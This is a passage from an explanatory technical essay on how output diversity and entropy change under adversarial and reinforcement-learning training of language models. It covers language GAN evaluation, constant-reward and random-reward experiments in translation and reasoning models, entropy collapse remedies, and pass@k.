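Several more language GANs followed, and nearly all the papers evaluated them this way. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues changed the temperature of an ordinary language model to show how little this evaluation proved. The temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 at temperature 1, they have 0.72, 0.20 and 0.07 at temperature 0.4. At a temperature close to zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Because these models generate without a prompt, it then writes the same text every time.

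The table gives scores on the artificial language. Caccia and colleagues took the GAN results from the original papers.

| System | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

Lowering the temperature, which takes no training, improved the score far more than any of the GANs had. The best score in the table belongs to a model that repeats a single sequence. Caccia's baseline likelihood model scored 0.36 worse than Yu's, a larger gap than SeqGAN's 0.30 improvement over Yu's.

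Separate scores for quality and variety don't show which of two models is better when one scores higher on quality and the other on variety. Caccia and colleagues therefore proposed the temperature sweep, in which they sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety. This gives a curve for each model instead of a point, and a model is clearly better if it has higher quality at every level of variety.

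For the comparison, they built a GAN based on SeqGAN, added improvements from several later papers, and searched 300 combinations of settings. The likelihood-trained model used the same code without the adversarial training and got only a sixth as many trials. It still had the better curve everywhere, on both the artificial language and news text. The extra trials should have favored the GAN, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain the result.

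The next table gives some of the scores on news text. BLEU-5 counts sequences of up to five words that also occur in real news. Self-BLEU-5 compares a model's sentences with one another, so a lower score means more variety.

| Text | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

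The likelihood-trained model beat LeakGAN on both measures. TextGAN's sentences were nearly all alike. BLEU is a doubtful measure of quality here, since two of the systems scored higher on it than human writing. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that their model matched the BLEU of real news, many of its sentences made little sense.

They also tracked the generator's entropy and saw it drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began. They suggest that this drop made individual samples look better and so led people to think GANs were superior. LeakGAN's developers had recommended training at a higher temperature to increase variety, but in a test with 30 GANs, the models adapted to the higher temperature and wrote less varied text afterwards.

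The result is also evidence against exposure bias being the main cause of poor text, because the likelihood-trained model did better even on long sentences, where a GAN should have had its largest advantage.

### Good samples and missing ones

Human ratings can mislead in the same way. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) point out in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* that raters usually see one sentence at a time. They can judge whether that sentence is good, but not whether the model has stopped producing other kinds of sentence.

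Semeniuta and colleagues therefore adapted the Fréchet distance, a measure from image generation. A separate network turns each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. The measure then compares the mean and spread of the vectors for generated sentences with those for real ones. If each vector were a single number, the distance would be

$$(\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{model}})^2+(\sigma_{\text{real}}-\sigma_{\text{model}})^2$$

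where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. A model that repeats one sentence has a σ of zero, so it scores badly even if the sentence is perfectly typical. In a test, Semeniuta and colleagues removed whole topics from a set of real sentences. The Fréchet distance rose steeply, but BLEU and self-BLEU did not detect the change.

They gave each type of model 100 tuning trials and retrained the best version seven times. The table compares an ordinary language model with the simplest version of SeqGAN, which gives one reward per sentence. The reverse score measures how well a new language model trained on the generated sentences predicts real text. It predicts badly if those sentences lack variety.

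| Measure | Language model | SeqGAN, one reward per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.37 | 3.49 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 0.273 | 0.316 |
| Reverse language model score (lower is better) | 80.3 | 94.6 |

SeqGAN's sentences got slightly higher ratings, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. It scored clearly worse on the two measures that account for variety. The version with rollouts, which is closest to Yu's original, got a human rating of only 2.78, so assigning credit to individual words more precisely did not help here either.

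The tuning results are even less favorable to GANs. After likelihood training, the generator's best learning rate by Fréchet distance was the lowest one, which in effect meant no adversarial training.

### Training without a head start

This might mean only that researchers had not yet found a good way to train language GANs. Every reasonably good one so far had started from likelihood training and then changed little. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) introduced ScratchGAN, which skips likelihood training and starts from random weights. Its discriminator scores the text after every word, so the generator can earn some reward before it can write a whole plausible sentence. ScratchGAN also uses very large batches to make the gradient less noisy, and several methods to stop the discriminator from memorizing its training data.

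ScratchGAN narrowed the gap considerably. On news text, its Fréchet distance was 0.015, compared with 0.084 for a version of SeqGAN without likelihood training. It also slightly beat a likelihood-trained model on this measure, on both news and Wikipedia text. All 50 training runs with different random seeds gave similar results, and none collapsed.

The case for ScratchGAN is weaker on other measures. Language model scores suggested that the likelihood-trained model wrote more varied text. On real news, ScratchGAN had a perplexity of 154, meaning it was about as uncertain as if choosing among 154 equally likely words at each step. The likelihood-trained model's perplexity was 42, but it was trained to minimize perplexity. The Fréchet distance may also favor ScratchGAN, because de Masson d'Autume and colleagues used that distance to choose their best models. They conclude that ScratchGAN gives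 up some local consistency for slightly better global consistency.

They also report that a simple model that looks only at the previous four words scored 20.67 on BLEU-5, almost the same as real news at 20.73, although its sentences were very poor.

ScratchGAN also qualifies the older finding that REINFORCE needs a pretrained model. REINFORCE can train a text generator from scratch when every word gets a reward and the batches are large enough, but the older finding still applies to rewards such as BLEU.

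### Win rates and variety in RLHF

The win rates that RLHF researchers usually report also don't measure variety, because the judge compares only one output from each model. If a model can write ten different stories for a prompt and one of them wins more often than the others, the model raises its win rate by writing only that one.

In 2023, Kirk and Mediratta measured variety directly on summarization and instruction-following tasks. They distinguished variety among answers to the same prompt from variety among answers to different prompts, which is low if, for example, a model answers everything in the same style. RLHF reduced both kinds compared with supervised fine-tuning, but models trained with it also did better on prompts unlike the training data. A win rate would reflect that improvement but not the loss of variety.

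Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss stage by stage. They used Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. All the versions start from the same base model:

- Think, which reasons before it answers, had supervised tuning on 2.3 million examples from two other models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.
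- Instruct, which answers directly, started from Think's supervised version and had more supervised tuning on data from a wider range of sources, then DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero had only reinforcement learning.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and measured the average distance between their meanings, again using a network that turns text into vectors. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

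| Model and task | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, average of 15 tasks | – | – | −7 | 93% |
| Think, creative writing | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct, creative writing | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| RL-Zero, creative writing | – | – | 0 | 100% |

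In creative writing, GPT-4.1 mini preferred each of the final Think and Instruct models to the base model in 97.3% of comparisons. But the tuned models' stories were less varied, which the win rate does not reflect. The base model's 16 stories were as varied as about seven completely different ones, while the tuned models' stories were only as varied as two or three.

Counting word sequences would have been misleading, because the lexical variety of Think's creative writing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Self-BLEU had a similar weakness in Semeniuta's test with missing topics.

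### How much of the loss comes from reinforcement learning

Supervised tuning caused most of the loss of diversity in these models. A smaller experiment in *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), which compared moderate with excessive supervised tuning before reinforcement learning, also suggests this. Excessive tuning cut the average entropy per token from 0.184 to 0.024. The excessively tuned model would have looked better on a test that allowed one answer per problem, because it solved 15.8% of mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 15.2% for the moderately tuned model. But extra attempts raised its share of solved problems by only 11.2 percentage points, compared with 15.3 for the moderately tuned model.

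The source of the supervised data seems to matter a lot. Instruct started from Think's supervised version, which had already narrowed, and its broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) tested this more directly. With the same number of training examples, a small model that learned from twelve teachers did better after reinforcement learning than one that learned from a single teacher.

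These results don't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of the narrowing. The Olmo models were trained with RLVR, which, unlike RLHF, rewards only tasks whose answers can be checked. RL-Zero kept all its variety in creative writing, but it won only about half of its comparisons with the base model, so training had hardly changed its stories. On school mathematics problems, where the reward did apply, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. Some of Think's narrowing in the supervised stage may also have come from reinforcement learning, because one of its two teachers, DeepSeek-R1, had been trained that way.

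Earlier work had suggested that supervised and reward-based tuning differ in kind. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured the variety of a model's next-token predictions separately from the variety of its finished outputs, and found that the two stages of tuning affected these measures differently.

Some loss of variety is also desirable, because wrong answers add to variety, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement with correct answers only. On the school mathematics problems, the average distance between answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, so most of the loss remained when wrong answers were excluded. On a programming test, the distance fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in Instruct, but among correct programs it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091. Most of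 the variety lost there came from programs that did not work, although the base model solved so few of the problems that its figure for correct programs is uncertain.

For open-ended text, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) also counted variety only among outputs of sufficient quality. According to Karouzos and colleagues, it found that models tuned on human preferences are more varied by this measure. This does not contradict the other results, because a base model may write many different stories but only a few good ones.

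### What RLHF researchers took from language GANs

Some of the vocabulary and tools of GAN research carried over to RLHF. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an online essay, likens the loss of variety after RLHF to mode collapse in earlier generative models. GAN researchers used that term when a generator covered only part of its training data. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports answer quality alongside self-BLEU, a metric researchers had introduced to evaluate language GANs. Its method improved the variety of summaries over PPO by an average of 18% in one small Llama model and 14% in another.

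The broader lesson, that measuring quality alone can hide a loss of variety, looks more like a rediscovery. Karouzos and colleagues cite none of the language GAN papers discussed here, and they did not run a temperature sweep. They sampled from every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1. When they checked the effect on the base model, the lower temperature had reduced its variety by only 11% on average, so it cannot explain the difference between the base and tuned models.

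Caccia's team would also have asked how good the base model's stories are at a temperature low enough to make them as repetitive as the tuned model's. A lower temperature is unlikely to make up for a 97% win rate, but it could account for part of a smaller advantage.

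## Narrower output distributions and the constant-reward experiment

Caccia's team had shown that lowering an ordinary language model's temperature raises its quality scores, and that adversarial training reduces a generator's entropy. In 2019 Choshen and colleagues suspected that many of the gains from reinforcement learning in translation had a similar explanation, and that training might mainly concentrate probability on tokens that were already likely, whatever the reward. To test this, they gave every translation the same reward.

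They called the concentration "peakiness" and measured it by the probability of the most likely token, the total probability of the ten most likely tokens, and the entropy, which falls as a distribution gets peakier.

They expected peakiness to rise because REINFORCE learns only from tokens that the model samples. A pretrained translation model already puts most of its probability on a few candidates, and training usually draws no more than 20 samples at a time, so the model rarely samples anything else. BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline nearly every sampled token becomes more probable, even when a less probable token would be better.

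### One step with a constant reward

The effect occurs even when the reward does not favor likely tokens. Suppose a model chooses among three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, every token earns a reward of 1, and the step size on the logits is 1. The sampled token's logit rises by 1 minus its probability, and every other token's logit falls by its own probability.

| Sampled token | Chance | Changes in the three logits | Probabilities afterwards | Entropy afterwards |
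|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | +0.4, −0.3, −0.1 | 0.741, 0.184, 0.075 | 0.728 |
| Second | 30% | −0.6, +0.7, −0.1 | 0.322, 0.590, 0.088 | 0.891 |
| Third | 10% | −0.6, −0.3, +0.9 | 0.413, 0.279, 0.308 | 1.084 |

The average change in every logit must be zero, because no change to the model can raise a constant reward. For the first token, the average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0. Yet the entropy falls from 0.898 to an average of 0.812.

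The first token's mean probability falls slightly, from 0.60 to 0.58, but the probability of the most likely token, whichever token that is after the step, rises from 0.60 to an average of 0.66. Random changes to the logits therefore narrow the distribution even though they have no preferred direction. The effect grows with the square of the step size, so a step of 0.1 lowers the entropy only about a hundredth as much, but real training takes many steps.

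Subtracting a baseline of 1 removes the effect completely, because the reward minus the baseline is then zero and no logit moves.

Choshen and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation at a realistic scale, with a softmax over 30,715 tokens. The starting logits came from a trained translation model as it decoded real sentences. Across 10,000 such distributions, a single step with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. They also tried a reward of 2 for one target token, 1 for the ten tokens that were initially most probable, and 0 for the rest. With these rewards, the entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 within 100,000 steps.

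The simulations are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. They used a learning rate of 0.1, because no smaller rate improved the reward, whereas rates in translation are typically around 0.0001. They also updated the same distribution repeatedly, while a translation system rarely trains on the same sentence and prefix more than a few times.

### Translation with every reward set to 1

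In the full experiment, Choshen and colleagues further trained a German–English transformer with REINFORCE on sentences from its original training data. They drew one sample at a time and used BLEU, estimated from rollouts, as the reward. The average entropy of the model's next-token predictions fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. Repeating the training with a constant reward of 1 raised it to 30.72, and several other reward functions gave between 30.73 and 30.84. Subtracting a baseline that made the average reward zero stopped the system from learning. A baseline normally speeds REINFORCE up, so this too suggested that the gain did not come from the information in the reward.

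The experiment shows that a gain of 0.4 BLEU alone is not evidence that a system has learned from its reward. The experiment is weaker evidence that peakiness caused the gain. Lowering the temperature helps a model that samples its output, as Caccia's did. But a translation system usually searches for a highly probable sentence, and if it takes the most probable word each time, a lower temperature doesn't change its output. Either peakiness must have helped through beam search, or training must also have changed which tokens ranked first. The constant-reward run may also have had some information about translation quality, because Choshen and colleagues used early stopping, which presumably chose the stopping point by the score on held-out translations.

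### The reply from domain adaptation

Kiegeland and Kreutzer pointed out in 2021 that a reward can teach a system little about data it has already trained on, so they used two starting models. One had already trained on the transcribed talks they used for reinforcement learning, while the other had trained on a different domain and had to adapt. The table gives BLEU with a beam size of 5 and the rise in the average probability of the most likely token, which measures peakiness.

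| Training | BLEU, familiar data | Rise in peakiness | BLEU, new domain | Rise in peakiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.12 | – | 20.35 | – |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 1% | 20.35 | 115% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 25% | 22.62 | 89% |
| The same with an average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 28% | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training (MRT) | 34.68 | 33% | 27.08 | 104% |
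| Fine-tuning on reference translations | – | – | 29.38 | 25% |

In the new domain, the constant reward made translations worse at the learning rate that worked well for the other methods. The score in the table is identical to the starting score, presumably because no later version of the model beat it. A learning rate ten times smaller prevented the decline but gained only 0.09 BLEU. Training the model on its own translations, which also reinforces whatever it produces, had much the same result.

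The baseline helped here, although it had prevented learning in the 2019 experiment. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute the benefit to negative rewards, which let training push the model away from bad translations. Rescaling the rewards to run from −0.5 to 0.5 also helped, raising BLEU from 22.62 to 23.50 without making the model's output distribution any peakier.

They conclude that gains in BLEU are not tied to peakiness, but their figures support a slightly weaker claim. In both settings, among the runs with an informative reward, those with larger BLEU gains generally also became peakier. But in the new domain, the constant-reward run became the peakiest of all and gained nothing, while fine-tuning gained the most and sharpened the distribution least. Peakiness alone did not improve the translations, so the most likely explanation is that learning from the reward produced both the BLEU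 gains and the peakiness in the runs with an informative reward.

The reply is less conclusive about the original experiment. On familiar data, the constant reward gained only 0.01 BLEU, so the earlier gain of 0.41 did not reappear. But peakiness rose by only 1% in that run, so it is a poor test of whether peakiness helps. The new-domain results don't settle the question either, because the system had much more to learn from the reward there. The two studies are compatible if informative rewards matter when a system has a lot to learn, and if the tiny gains on familiar data come partly from something other than the information in the reward.

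### Sampling at a higher temperature

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied the temperature at which the model sampled during training. A higher temperature spreads the samples over more tokens. In the new domain it did limit peakiness, but it also reduced the gain:

| Training temperature | Rise in peakiness | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95% | 23.82 |
| 1.0 | 89% | 22.62 |
| 1.2 | 79% | 21.58 |

On familiar data the temperature hardly affected BLEU.

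The effect on peakiness is the opposite of what Caccia and colleagues had found with GANs, which adapted to a higher training temperature. For example, suppose a model trained at a temperature of 2 learns to choose one token 80% of the time and another 20%. The temperature divides the logits, so the gap between the two tokens' logits must be 2 ln 4, or 2.77. At a temperature of 1, the same logits give 94% and 6%, so training at a high temperature has made the model's ordinary output less varied.

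The type of reward may explain the difference. A GAN's discriminator trains the model to reproduce the distribution of human text at any training temperature, whereas BLEU favors the best translation and sets no target for variety. Brief training on BLEU therefore doesn't push the model to compensate for the temperature, and sampling more widely just spreads the updates over more tokens.

Comparing a language model before and after reinforcement learning raises a similar question, because training changes the model's entropy at a given temperature. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that, on one set of competition problems at a temperature of 0.6, the base model had an entropy of 0.47 and the trained model 0.22. The researchers raised the trained model's temperature to 0.9 to match the base model's entropy. This resembles Caccia's temperature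 sweep, but it compares the models at one level of entropy instead of many. They also found that the base model's accuracy fell at temperatures above 1 while the trained model's stayed fairly stable, as one would expect if training had sharpened its distribution.

### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Researchers working on RLVR call the narrowing "entropy collapse", because it can continue until the model stops exploring. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, related a model's test score R to its entropy H by the formula

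$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. On this account, training exchanges entropy for performance. The score cannot rise above b − a, which it reaches when the entropy is zero.

They also estimated how one update changes the entropy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give the estimate as

$$H_{\text{new}}-H_{\text{old}}\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x),\,A(x,y)\big)$$

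where A is the advantage. Entropy falls when likely answers earn more than unlikely ones, which is the normal situation for a competent model, and rises when unlikely answers earn more.

For a constant reward, the covariance is zero, so the formula predicts no change in entropy, but entropy in the three-token example fell by almost a tenth. The formula misses this drop because it includes only changes proportional to the step size, and the peakiness effect depends on the square of the step size. Chen and colleagues make the same objection for random rewards and add that the formula leaves out clipping.

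Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, analyze a model that repeatedly samples answers and receives a reward of 1 for all of them. The average update is zero, but they prove that the expected entropy still falls at every step, provided that the entropy is a concave function of the parameters along each possible update. A single step can raise the entropy, but over many steps the sampling noise accumulates and the entropy drifts down.

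This is the constant-reward effect of 2019, derived more generally. Huang's team cites Cui but not Choshen, so it counts as a rediscovery.

Huang and colleagues also tested a reward of −1 for every answer. This penalizes likely answers most often, but in the three-token example the entropy still falls on average, from 0.898 to 0.841. It rises to 0.977 when the model samples the most likely token, which happens 60% of the time, and drops to 0.620 or 0.690 when the model samples one of the other two. Huang and colleagues predicted this pattern of rare but large drops and observed it in training. They also found that runs with baselines or similar ways of reducing variance lost less entropy than runs without them and reached about the same reward, which fits the finding that a baseline weakens the peakiness effect.

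Some of the fall in entropy is harmless. If a model answers a question correctly with probability ρ, its entropy is

$$H=h(\rho)+\rho H^{+}+(1-\rho)H^{-}$$

where H⁺ and H⁻ are the entropies of its correct and wrong answers, and h(ρ), which is at most 0.69, is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found that H⁻ was usually several times H⁺. Suppose they are 60 and 20. If accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, the total entropy falls from 48.6 to 32.6, although neither the correct answers nor the wrong ones have become less varied. This could explain much of the relation between entropy and performance without supposing that the model improves by using up its entropy.

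Other evidence also weakens the idea of a fixed exchange between entropy and performance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance can keep improving without entropy falling, and that the correlation between the two depends heavily on the task. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model still solved 71.0% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The best method on that test reached 77.2%. Cui's relation may describe how a particular kind of run develops, but entropy is a poor guide to which method works better.

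### Keeping entropy up

The most direct remedy is to reward entropy itself, as *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) does by adding an entropy term during training. The idea came from observing that words connecting steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy, and that models often check or correct themselves where entropy is high.

Another remedy changes the clipping in PPO and GRPO, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before clipping takes effect, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The probability of a useful but rare token therefore rises slowly. DAPO raises only the upper limit, a method often called "clip-higher".

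Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this works. They analyzed random rewards so that the reward itself could not push entropy either way. The tokens that reach the limits tend to be improbable, so the upper limit lowers entropy by stopping their probabilities from rising further, and the lower limit raises it by stopping them from falling further. These effects depend on the pretrained model concentrating its probability on a few tokens and do not hold for every distribution. Where they hold, researchers can raise entropy by loosening the upper limit or tightening the lower one.

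Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a small fraction of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. The *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, a training library, gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO scored 45.8, GRPO with a looser upper limit 47.2, Clip-Cov 50.3 and KL-Cov 52.2.

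Later results with Clip-Cov are mixed. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, it had the best average accuracy on the 3-billion-parameter model, but on the larger model its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000 and never recovered. The answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and nearly all of them failed, so the rewards gave almost no signal for recovery. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a long run in which entropy fell only from about 0.73 to 0.64 with Clip-Cov, after several other attempts to control it had failed.

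*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* attributes the collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage and adjusts how much they count. In the three-token example too, a reward of +1 lowers the expected entropy more (by 0.086) than a reward of −1 does (by 0.057).

Huang's team aimed to preserve only the variety among correct answers. An ordinary KL penalty discourages any departure from the starting model, including a shift from wrong answers to right ones. Their conditional version penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers and does not apply to wrong answers. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, and it was more accurate with the conditional penalty than with an ordinary one that preserved about as much variety among correct answers.

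### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues ran a version of the constant-reward experiment on reasoning models and got much larger gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics that initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, with a series of increasingly uninformative rewards.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
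|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| An answer matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a reward half the time, at random) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

A constant reward has no effect in this set-up because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which acts as the baseline that removes the effect in the three-token example. Shao and colleagues confirmed this with a reward of 0 for every answer. Random rewards are closer to the 2019 experiment because they contain no information but still produce an update each time. In the three-token example, choosing a reward of +1 or −1 by coin flip lowers the expected entropy from 0.898 to 0.827.

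A narrower distribution helps only if it concentrates on good outputs. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, a gain about 70% as large as that from random rewards. The same opening lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random rewards did little for most of the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tried, and made some of them worse.

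Code explains only part of the effect. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-label reward helped as much as before on MATH-500. Wrong labels may carry some information, because many are close to the right answer and a model has to reason fairly well to reach them.

Shao and colleagues cite Choshen's 2019 paper for the idea that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has. However, the gain in translation came with no change of strategy comparable to the switch to code.

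It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen a common habit more often than they weaken it. Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, which gives probable tokens more room to rise in probability. They removed it in three ways, and none reproduced the increase in code and accuracy over 650 steps. Results without clipping varied widely between random seeds. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in their June 2025 abstract, but named clipping as the explanation in their February 2026 revision. Park's team also links the gains to clipping, through the fall in entropy it causes, and reports the same mechanism in a broad set of model families.

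Chen and colleagues disagree, calculating that the bias from clipping is too small for a model to learn from. They also find that lower entropy does not reliably improve performance, and report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model related to Qwen. They propose that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards do less damage.

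Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the main evidence. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. On a benchmark free of problems the model had seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao's results also support this explanation. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the gains from rewards other than correct answers ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

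The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found that the model's usual chat format substantially lowered its accuracy before training, so some of the gain may come from learning to handle the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several papers, including Shao's, and argue that a trained model should at least beat its own base model with a good prompt.

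Attempts to reproduce the effect in other settings have often failed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that random rewards eventually made a Llama model worse, contrary to Chen's results. Chen and colleagues also describe experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. These studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, which could explain some of the disagreement.

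Memorized test problems cannot fully explain the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used OLMo-2, whose developers released copies from many points in its training. Random rewards had little effect on copies from the main pretraining stage, but began to produce large gains in some runs once the model entered the next stage, which used more high-quality and task-focused data.

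To test Chen's explanation, Mao and colleagues trained two copies, from just before and just after this change, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier copy gained 0.6. Both copies saw the same wrongly rewarded answers, so the difference must lie in the models themselves.

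The results depended on chance more than the averages show. With the earlier copy's answers, the best of the later copy's 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run accounts for about 92% of the group's total gain, and the other fifteen gained less than half a percentage point on average. Random rewards can therefore lead a capable model to a much better way of answering, but they seldom did in this test.

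## Whether reinforcement learning can promote text the starting model finds unlikely

The habits that random rewards strengthened, such as writing Python code, were already common in the model's answers. Reinforcement learning is harder when the model hardly ever writes text that deserves the reward, because on-policy training learns only from what the model samples. The table shows the chance that a model produces the right answer to a question at least once.

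| Probability of the right answer | 1 sample | 16 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 81% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 15% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.16% | 9.7% |

If a training run samples 16 answers to a question on each of 20 passes, an answer with a 1-in-10,000 chance per sample has a 97% chance of never appearing, and so of never being reinforced.

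The average update shows the same problem. In a model that writes a single token, REINFORCE changes the logit of token i on average by

$$\eta\,p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where η is the step size, $p_i$ the token's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the model's current average reward. If a token earns one point more than the average and η is 1, its logit rises by an average of 0.3 per step when its probability is 30%, but by only 0.0001 when its probability is 1 in 10,000.

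### Second place and below in translation

Choshen and colleagues measured how much this matters in translation. In their simulation, averaged over 100 starting distributions, the token with the highest reward became the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most likely. If it had started lower than fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the number they estimated for real training. MRT also succeeded when the token started second and struggled when it started third or lower.

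Their actual translation model already ranked the reference token first in about two thirds of contexts, and fourth or lower in about half of the rest. If the simulation is a good guide, reinforcement learning could therefore not correct the model's top choice in about one context in six. After training with BLEU as the reward, more reference tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second, with little consistent change in the rest of the top ten. Choshen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning is likely to help only where the starting model is "nearly" correct. They added that choosing among the model's top candidates might achieve the same gain more easily.

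The simulation may be too pessimistic, for two reasons. First, it used no baseline, so a lower-reward word favored early on could take most of the probability before the model had sampled the target often enough. Choshen and colleagues mention that their simulations converged faster with rewards centered on zero. Second, the simulation adjusted the logits for only one context. A real network shares its parameters between contexts, so learning from one sentence can raise the probability of the right word in another.

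Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested directly whether reference tokens moved up in the model's ranking, by counting how many held each rank before and after training on familiar data. Sampling at a higher temperature and subtracting a baseline from the reward each moved more of these tokens out of the lowest rank. The tokens did not necessarily reach the top, however, and the model trained at a temperature of 1.2 scored 34.15 BLEU, compared with 34.12 before training.

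The results in the new domain are stronger evidence against the pessimistic view. A system that always picks the most probable word changes its output only when a different word becomes the most probable. MRT raised the BLEU score of such a system from 19.74 to 26.98, so training must have changed the top-ranked word in many contexts. The scores don't show how low the new top-ranked words had ranked before training. Still, a model that gained seven points was not "nearly" correct before training, at least by the standards of 2019.

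### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers working on reasoning models ask the same question about whole solutions, and usually answer it with pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k samples. They draw n samples for each problem, count the c correct ones, and average this estimate over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Training can raise a model's pass@k at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves the first 5% of the time and the second 1% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Training has raised pass@1 from 3% to 40% but lowered pass@256 from 96% to 50%.

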